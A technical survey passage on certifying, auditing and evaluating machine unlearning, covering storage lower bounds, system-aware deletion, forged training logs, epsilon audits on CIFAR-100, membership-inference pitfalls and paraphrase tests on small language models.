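Several unlearning methods for neural networks use only the trained model and the forget set. Radić and colleagues prove that such methods cannot work in general, because a trained model may have lost information that a deletion needs. Suppose a model is a threshold set at the lowest score with a positive label. If the lowest positive scores are 40 and 41 in one dataset and 40 and 90 in another, both datasets give a threshold of 40. After the record at 40 is deleted, the correct thresholds are 41 and 90. The unlearning method receives the same inputs in both cases, so it must return the same distribution over thresholds, which cannot match both.

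That distribution cannot be close to both references. Suppose that, on an empty request, M has a 99% chance of staying near the model it receives. Then ε, in Rényi divergence of order 20, must be at least 3.9 for two such datasets and at least 6.9 for a thousand. For a hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, the correct models can be arbitrarily far apart, so with noise of a fixed size, no finite ε holds for every dataset.

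Ridge regression has the same problem. Suppose each record belongs to one category and has the answer +1 or −1, and the model fits one weight per category. A category with equal numbers of +1 and −1 answers has weight 0, whether it has two records or six. With a penalty of 1, deleting a +1 record should change the weight to −1/2 if there were two records and to −1/6 if there were six. The correct update depends on the number of records, which the model doesn't store. Here that number is the category's entry in the Hessian, which Sekhari and colleagues save.

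Radić and colleagues also calculate how much a model must store. For a threshold on N possible positions and n records, the ordinary model contains log₂(N/n) bits of information about the data. Supporting up to m deletions using only the model and the forget set takes about m times as much, provided that m is at most n/2 and the error allowed is small. With N = 1,024,000 and n = 1,000, the model contains 10 bits, and preparing for 100 deletions takes about 1,000 bits. The natural way to do this is to store the next hundred positive positions. The bound does not determine how a larger model should store such information, and nobody has worked it out for modern neural networks.

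A company may have thrown away the original data without saving anything. It can then use surrogate data, meaning other records that resemble the originals. Radić and colleagues cite certified methods of this kind, which get their guarantees from a surrogate distribution or from the model's own curvature. The mechanism of Sekhari and colleagues shows what the substitution costs. If the developer estimates the Hessian from surrogate data and the estimate is wrong by at most e in any direction, the corrected model moves by up to a further

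mCe/(λ²n).

This error grows with m/n, not (m/n)². Once it dominates, the capacity again depends on √d, as in private training. With e = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the error is only a twentieth of the effect that private training has to hide, but for ten deletions from a million records it is 500 times the error of the correction with the true Hessian.

The certificate also depends on an accurate value of e, which the developer cannot measure once the original data is gone. A developer who still has the data can save the true Hessian instead, if there is enough memory to store it.

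### Protecting only what the system has stored

Exact deletion from a linear classifier also requires storing the entire dataset, according to a proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cited in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025). Lu and colleagues respond by weakening the guarantee. The usual definitions protect against an observer who knows all of R, an assumption that Lu and colleagues consider unrealistic for records that a company never stored.

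Suppose a company trains on a random thousand of its million records and discards the rest. When one of the thousand people leaves, the company retrains on the other 999. This fails the usual definition, because retraining on the retained data R would draw a fresh thousand. But someone who breaks into the system would find only 999 records and a model trained on them.

The system-aware definition covers everything the system stores after a deletion, including the model and any saved records or statistics. For every D there must be a subset D′, chosen without knowledge of U, such that for every U this stored state is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the state after training on D′ without U. In one respect this is stricter than certified removal, which covers only the published model. For example, the Hessian that Sekhari and colleagues save was computed at a model influenced by the deleted records,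 and their certificate does not cover it.

Lu and colleagues build an exact algorithm for linear classification. It goes through the records in order and stores one only if its features point in a direction the stored records do not yet cover well. The classifier is a regression on the stored records. Because the rule ignores the labels, removing one stored record never makes another unnecessary, so a deletion leaves the system in the state that training on the remaining stored records would produce. Deleting a record that was not stored requires no change.

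With a million records, ten features and a storage setting of 0.25, the algorithm should in theory store about 4,400 records, ignoring constants. If deletion requests are random, only about one in 230 requires any work. But at this setting, the accuracy guarantee covers the deletion of fewer than one stored record. Raising the setting to 0.5 increases that number but also raises the error bound above 1. The experiments were more encouraging. The algorithm deleted records much faster and used less memory than SISA or the correction of Sekhari and colleagues, at similar accuracy.

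The guarantee can fail against someone who knows a discarded record. Suppose the system needs to store only one record per direction, and Alice and Bob are the only people in the data with a rare condition. Alice comes first, so the system stores her record and discards Bob's. After it deletes her record, it has none from anyone with the condition. If she had never taken part, it would have stored Bob's. Anyone who sees the memory and knows Bob was in the data can conclude that somebody with the condition came before him.

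Lu and colleagues state a theorem that the stored records never reveal more about the deleted records than R does, but this example contradicts it. R contains only Bob whether or not Alice took part, so it reveals nothing about her. The stored set is empty in one case and contains Bob in the other, so it reveals one full bit if she was equally likely to take part or not. Their proof treats R as already divided into stored and discarded records, but that division reveals whether Alice took part. A company can rely on this guarantee only if nobody outside the company knows whose records it discarded.

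## Checking a deletion, and what a certificate does not promise

Every certificate described so far is a property of a procedure. A person who asks for deletion can at best inspect the updated weights, and cannot tell from them which procedure was used.

### Forging a training record

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, asked what a company could show an inspector to prove that it had retrained. One candidate is a log of the training run, which lists the weights before each step and the batch of records used in it. The inspector repeats each step and accepts the log if the new weights match the logged ones to within a small tolerance, which is needed because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

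A dishonest company can pass this test without retraining. Suppose the model is a single number w and each record x has the loss ½(w − x)², so its gradient is w − x. The batches {2, 6} and {3, 5} both have the average gradient w − 4, so a training step on either gives the same update. When the owner of the 6 asks for deletion, the company replaces {2, 6} with {3, 5} in the log. Every logged step can still be reproduced exactly and the 6 no longer appears in the log, but the model has not changed. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

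They prove that large batches make forging easy. Averaging over b records divides the variance of a step by b, so the probability p that a random batch's step lands further than t from the average step is at most σ²/(bt²), where σ² is the variance for a single record. If two steps both land within t of the average, they are within 2t of each other, and a company that can try many replacement batches will almost certainly find one whose step lands within t. It therefore has about a 1 − p chance of succeeding at each step. If p is 1% and the deleted record appeared in 40 batches, the company has about a 67% chance of forging all 40. Batches ten times as large raise this to 96%.

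They also tried it on LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, forging a sample of single steps rather than a whole training run. For each sampled step that had used the deleted image, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the one whose step landed closest to the original step's result. With batches of 1,000, the remaining error was about 0.000001, and it stayed below 0.0001 when they had only 1,000 images to draw from. The error is small partly because one image has little effect in such a large batch. At their step size of 0.01, swapping one image in 1,000 for any other moves the result by at most 0.00002 times the largest gradient, even without searching for a close match.

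Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is about the algorithm it ran, and that forging invalidates all existing approximate methods. The second conclusion goes too far for certified removal, which compares distributions and so allows both procedures to produce the same model. Leaving the model unchanged still fails in general, because the reference is honest training on R, which does not pick its batches to imitate an earlier run. Forging does defeat the evidence that a company followed its certified procedure, and Thudi and colleagues say that certified methods need a check that the procedure was followed.

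Later work disputes how practical forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) argues that an attack matters only if its errors are as small as ordinary rounding differences, and that existing attacks leave larger errors that an inspector can detect. It also cites Baluta and colleagues, who would accept no error at all, since a computer that repeats the same floating-point operations should get the same result. That standard requires the inspector to reproduce the company's hardware and software exactly. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that under a mild condition on the data, a randomly drawn record has a vanishingly small chance of being a forgery. The proof does not cover data engineered for forging, which a company that wants to cheat may use.

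A company could also prove its computation cryptographically. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince an inspector that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Thudi and colleagues had already noticed a gap in this idea, because a company can correctly carry out a step on a forged batch. *zkUnlearner* adds defences against two known attacks, random search and replacing a record with its nearest neighbour in the same class, but does not rule out others. Ordinary users would lack the resources to check such proofs, so Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator do it.

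### Estimating ε by attack

An auditor who can run the procedure can test it directly. Sarmasarkar and colleagues published such an audit in July 2026. Its main test bed was a small network that classifies CIFAR-100 photographs with about 55% accuracy:

1. Set aside 4,500 of the 45,000 training images as candidates and divide them into batches.
2. Pick half of these batches at random, train on them together with the other 40,500 images, and then delete them with the method under test.
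3. Give the auditor the resulting model. The auditor guesses which batches the method deleted and which the model never saw, and may abstain on some of them.
4. Repeat, and convert the average number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε that holds with 95% confidence.

The conversion in step 4 requires the retain set to be the same in every run. If a method satisfies ε with δ = 0, any two of its output distributions are then within 2ε of each other, as in Gunn's proof. There are 20 ways to choose half of six batches, so the auditor can name the right half with a probability of at most e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 19). At ε = 1 this is 28%, compared with 5% for blind guessing. An auditor who does better than 28% has shown that ε is above 1.

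The table gives the results on CIFAR-100 for a random forget set and for one drawn from classes largely absent from the retain set.

| Method | Lower bound on ε, random set | Lower bound on ε, separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning with clipped weights, stated ε from 1 to 100,000 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning on R | 81.5 | 84 |
| Raising the loss on U, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |
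| Newton-type update of Zhang and colleagues | 142.5 | 10 |

Rewind-to-Delete also had small lower bounds. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe the results as a sharp separation between methods with proofs and methods without them. The high figures are strong evidence, since an ε of 80 means that the deletion hid almost nothing. The low figures are much weaker evidence because the audit could not have produced high ones for the certified methods. It tested those methods with six batches of 750 images and 100 test runs, so even an auditor who guessed right every time could have shown only that ε was above about 3.2. For the other methods, it used 4,500 batches of one image, and the limit was about 1,000.

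Batch size also changes the score of a method that clearly leaks. Raising the loss on U scored about 80 to 90 with single images but at most 1.3 with batches of 500. Sarmasarkar and colleagues did use a more sensitive guessing rule for the certified methods, and they argue that noise makes single images impossible to tell apart. The test of Rewind-to-Delete has a further problem because the method's proof requires full-batch training. The resulting model was only about 4% accurate, so it had learned little that it could leak.

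The audit also assumes δ = 0, but a certificate based on Gaussian noise always has a positive δ, so a high reading cannot strictly refute it. The figure of 142.5 would also be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' stated ε of between 100 and 5,000, though it does confirm that their update gives no useful protection at the usual noise level. Multiplying the noise by ten reduced the lower bound to 0.2, but test accuracy fell from 51% to 19%.

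To find out how much of the gap came from a weak auditor, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used models simple enough to analyse. They tested Sekhari and colleagues' correction on a model with one weight, and output perturbation on a linear regression, choosing data that made the deleted records as influential as possible. The auditor examined the weights directly.

| Stated ε | Measured, Newton correction | Measured, output perturbation |
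|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10.2 (ceiling) |
| 800 | 10.2 (ceiling) | not tested |

Here the gap comes mostly from the proof. The noise must hide the largest error that the proof allows, and in the most damaging case found for the Newton correction, the real error was 22% of that limit. For logistic regression it was 0.003%, and the audit measured an ε of zero. A certificate can therefore be correct even if the measured ε is well below the stated one. The developer may be adding more noise than the tested records need, though another record might still need all of it.

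An audit takes far more computation than retraining. One cycle of training and deletion took 45 minutes to an hour on an NVIDIA RTX 4000 graphics card. Testing a single setting of a certified method takes 50 practice runs for each of the 20 halves, plus 100 test runs, which adds up to at least 825 hours on one card. All the experiments took about two weeks, so they must have run on many cards at once. The auditor also needs to run the company's code on chosen data. The audit is therefore useful to developers and regulators who want to examine a method, but it does not tell a particular person whether the company deleted their record.

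### A test that retraining always passes

Many papers use a simpler check, a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data. If the attack does poorly on the deleted records, the deletion counts as a success. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, point out that retraining without the deleted records does not always get the best score on this test. Suppose the attacker guesses "trained on" whenever the model is confident. If the deleted records happen to be easier to classify than the ones used for comparison, the attacker will tend to guess that a retrained model was trained on them.

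Their remedy is a game in which a referee randomly divides the data into a retain set and equal-sized forget and test sets. The developer trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then deletes the forget set from it. The attacker receives the updated model and a stream of records, all from the forget set or all from the test set, and guesses which. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often they answer "forget set" in the two cases, averaged over all possible divisions of the data. Each division can be paired with one in which the forget and test sets are swapped. Retraining on the retain set alone gives the same distribution of models for both divisions, so any bias towards easy photographs cancels and the advantage is exactly zero.

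A certificate also limits the advantage. The two deletions in a pair of twins leave the same retain set, so the two models are 2ε-indistinguishable when δ = 0. The conversion to statistical distance given earlier then bounds the advantage by (e^(2ε) − 1)/(e^(2ε) + 1), which is 0.10 at ε = 0.1 and 0.76 at ε = 1.

Averaging over every division is impossible in practice, so Tu and colleagues approximate it with a test that compares a division with its twin. They define the quality of a deletion as one minus the advantage of the best possible attacker, but an experiment can only try known attacks, so a high score means only that those attacks failed. The score is also an average over records, so one badly exposed outlier may barely change it, whereas a certificate has to hold for the outlier too.

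### Slightly altered records

A deleted record may leave a trace that the record itself does not reveal. Hsu and colleagues add a small disturbance to a deleted photograph, too small for a person to notice, and ask whether the updated model still classifies it correctly when a retrained model does not. They call this residual knowledge and measure it as a ratio:

r = P(updated model is right) / P(retrained model is right)

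where both probabilities are over random disturbances of up to a fixed size. A ratio above 1 suggests that the updated model still knows something about the area around the record. They give the example of a person who has opted out of payment by face recognition, and whose slightly altered image still opens the account.

In experiments that deleted half of one class from CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the deleted photographs had residual knowledge at a disturbance of about 0.03. Plain fine-tuning on R left the ratio about as high as in the original model. The fine-tuned model also classified every deleted photograph correctly, whereas a retrained model misclassified 9.5% of them.

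Some of this effect would appear even between two retrained models. Suppose one recognises 90% of the disturbed copies of a photograph and the other recognises 60%. The ratio is 1.5 in one order and 0.67 in the other, and the average, 1.08, is above 1. The 7% figure comes from single trained models, so it needs a comparison between retrained models.

Hsu and colleagues concede that a certificate also covers a model's answers on perturbed inputs, but they state that a certified method becomes easier to detect with some positive probability that depends on ε and δ. The second claim cannot hold in general, because exact deletion meets every such certificate and leaves the distributions of unlearned and retrained models identical. Their evidence therefore counts against deletion methods for deep networks that lack a meaningful certificate, and against tests that use only the original records.

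Their own method fine-tunes on R while raising the loss on disturbed copies of the deleted photographs. It kept the ratio near 1 for very small disturbances and pushed it lower for larger ones. It also got 14.6% of the deleted photographs wrong, more than the retrained model. An observer can infer from an unusually high error on particular records that they were deleted.

### New wording for a deleted fact

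Language models have a similar problem with paraphrases. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught nine small open models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, a set of invented facts, some to be forgotten and others kept. For each model they built a reference by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. They applied several deletion methods with various settings, producing 820 updated models across 45 combinations of model and random seed.

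Researchers usually compare an unlearned model with a retrained one on the wording used in training. On paraphrases that no training had used, models that passed this comparison still assigned the right answer about 17 times the probability they would have if they had never been trained on the fact (a gap of 2.82 in the natural logarithm). Two retrainings also differ from each other, by about 0.9 on this scale for the more variable facts in most model families and by 2.9 in the noisiest family. The gap is therefore large compared with this variation for most families, but not for the noisiest one.

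Methods that adjust a loss, including gradient ascent, mostly suppressed the wording they trained on. Methods that edited the weights directly made the model forget the paraphrases too, but damaged facts it should have kept. As with the feature injection test, a model can match the reference on what a test measures and differ elsewhere. A certificate with a small ε would rule this out, because it covers every possible question, but none of the methods Yang and Yeung tested has one.

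Testing with paraphrases does not establish deletion either. Yang and Yeung built a model that kept all its knowledge and only penalized the words of the answers it was supposed to forget. In 12 of the 45 cases it passed every test that relied only on the model's outputs, including a comparison with the retrained reference. Briefly training it further on the facts would have exposed it, because it relearns them at once.

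### What other people's records reveal

After certified removal, a model may still retain anything it could learn from the remaining records, including facts about the person whose data was deleted. If Alice deletes her profile but a colleague's page names her employer, a model retrained without her profile can still learn where she works.

The TOFU benchmark has the same problem even though its authors are invented. Yang and Yeung used its official retrained model, which never saw the 10% of authors to be forgotten. That model gave the right answers about those authors a negative log-probability of 0.5 to 2, while comparable questions on facts no model had learned scored around 8. A model can partly guess facts about the unseen authors because they follow patterns in the rest of the data. A test that required complete ignorance would therefore reject the retrained model, and such a test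 did reject every candidate Yang and Yeung tried. They prove that in such cases nobody can determine the right amount of forgetting from the updated models and unrelated questions alone, without retraining.

### The case against retraining as the target

Generative models can produce material close to works they never trained on. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) give the example of an image generator that was trained only on openly licensed pictures but drew SpongeBob SquarePants on request. The model's owner has nothing to delete, yet the copyright holder still has a complaint. From examples like this, they conclude in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that retraining is the wrong target. They draw on *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a position paper by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues that warns policymakers not to expect too much of unlearning.

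They give a second example from image classification. Retraining without a set of ImageNet photographs cut accuracy on those photographs from 84% to 33%. But when the model returned a list of labels designed to include the right one about 95% of the time, the list included it nearly as often as before. This is weak evidence of remaining knowledge, because a less confident model returns a longer list, and a long enough list includes the right label whatever the model has learned.

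Two more objections concern indistinguishability itself. The first is that a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Alkhatib and colleagues flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, changing the weights by at most 2% in relative size, and accuracy fell by 12 to 82 points. This is a good reason not to judge a deletion by the distance between parameters, as the w₇ example also showed. It does not apply to certified removal, whose guarantee covers the model's outputs as well as its weights. The second objection is that forging undermines a company's evidence for any claim about how it trained a model.

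Their alternative, output control, sets two limits on what the updated model produces. Its outputs must be acceptable with probability at least 1 − α on the kind of data to be kept, and unacceptable with probability at least β on the kind of data to be forgotten. The developer chooses what counts as acceptable and certifies the limits on a sample of test data. For example, a developer could promise that the system reveals a user's private information in at most 1% of its outputs. A customer can understand this promise more easily than an ε, and checking it doesn't require a retrained model.

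However, the guarantee is an average over the expected questions. Someone looking for Alice's address can ask in many ways, and if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded would be about 63%. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fail when people's questions differ from the test data, and they point to statistical methods that allow for such shifts. They also accept that data protection law concerns the use of personal data as well as a system's outputs.

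The main objection to output control is that it can leave the information in the weights. Alkhatib and colleagues distinguish output control from filtering answers, but their definition allows any mechanism, so a model with a good filter meets it. Yang and Yeung's penalised model shows how well a filter can imitate forgetting. Anyone who obtains the weights can remove the filter, and a company that releases them publicly lets everyone do so. The filtered system would also fail deletion-compliance, for the same reason as the answer-rejecting method of Tiwary and colleagues. Alkhatib and colleagues agree that preventing people from reconstructing training data from the weights is a separate and necessary goal. The European Data Protection Board's test for an anonymous model covers both extracting personal data from the model and obtaining it through queries.
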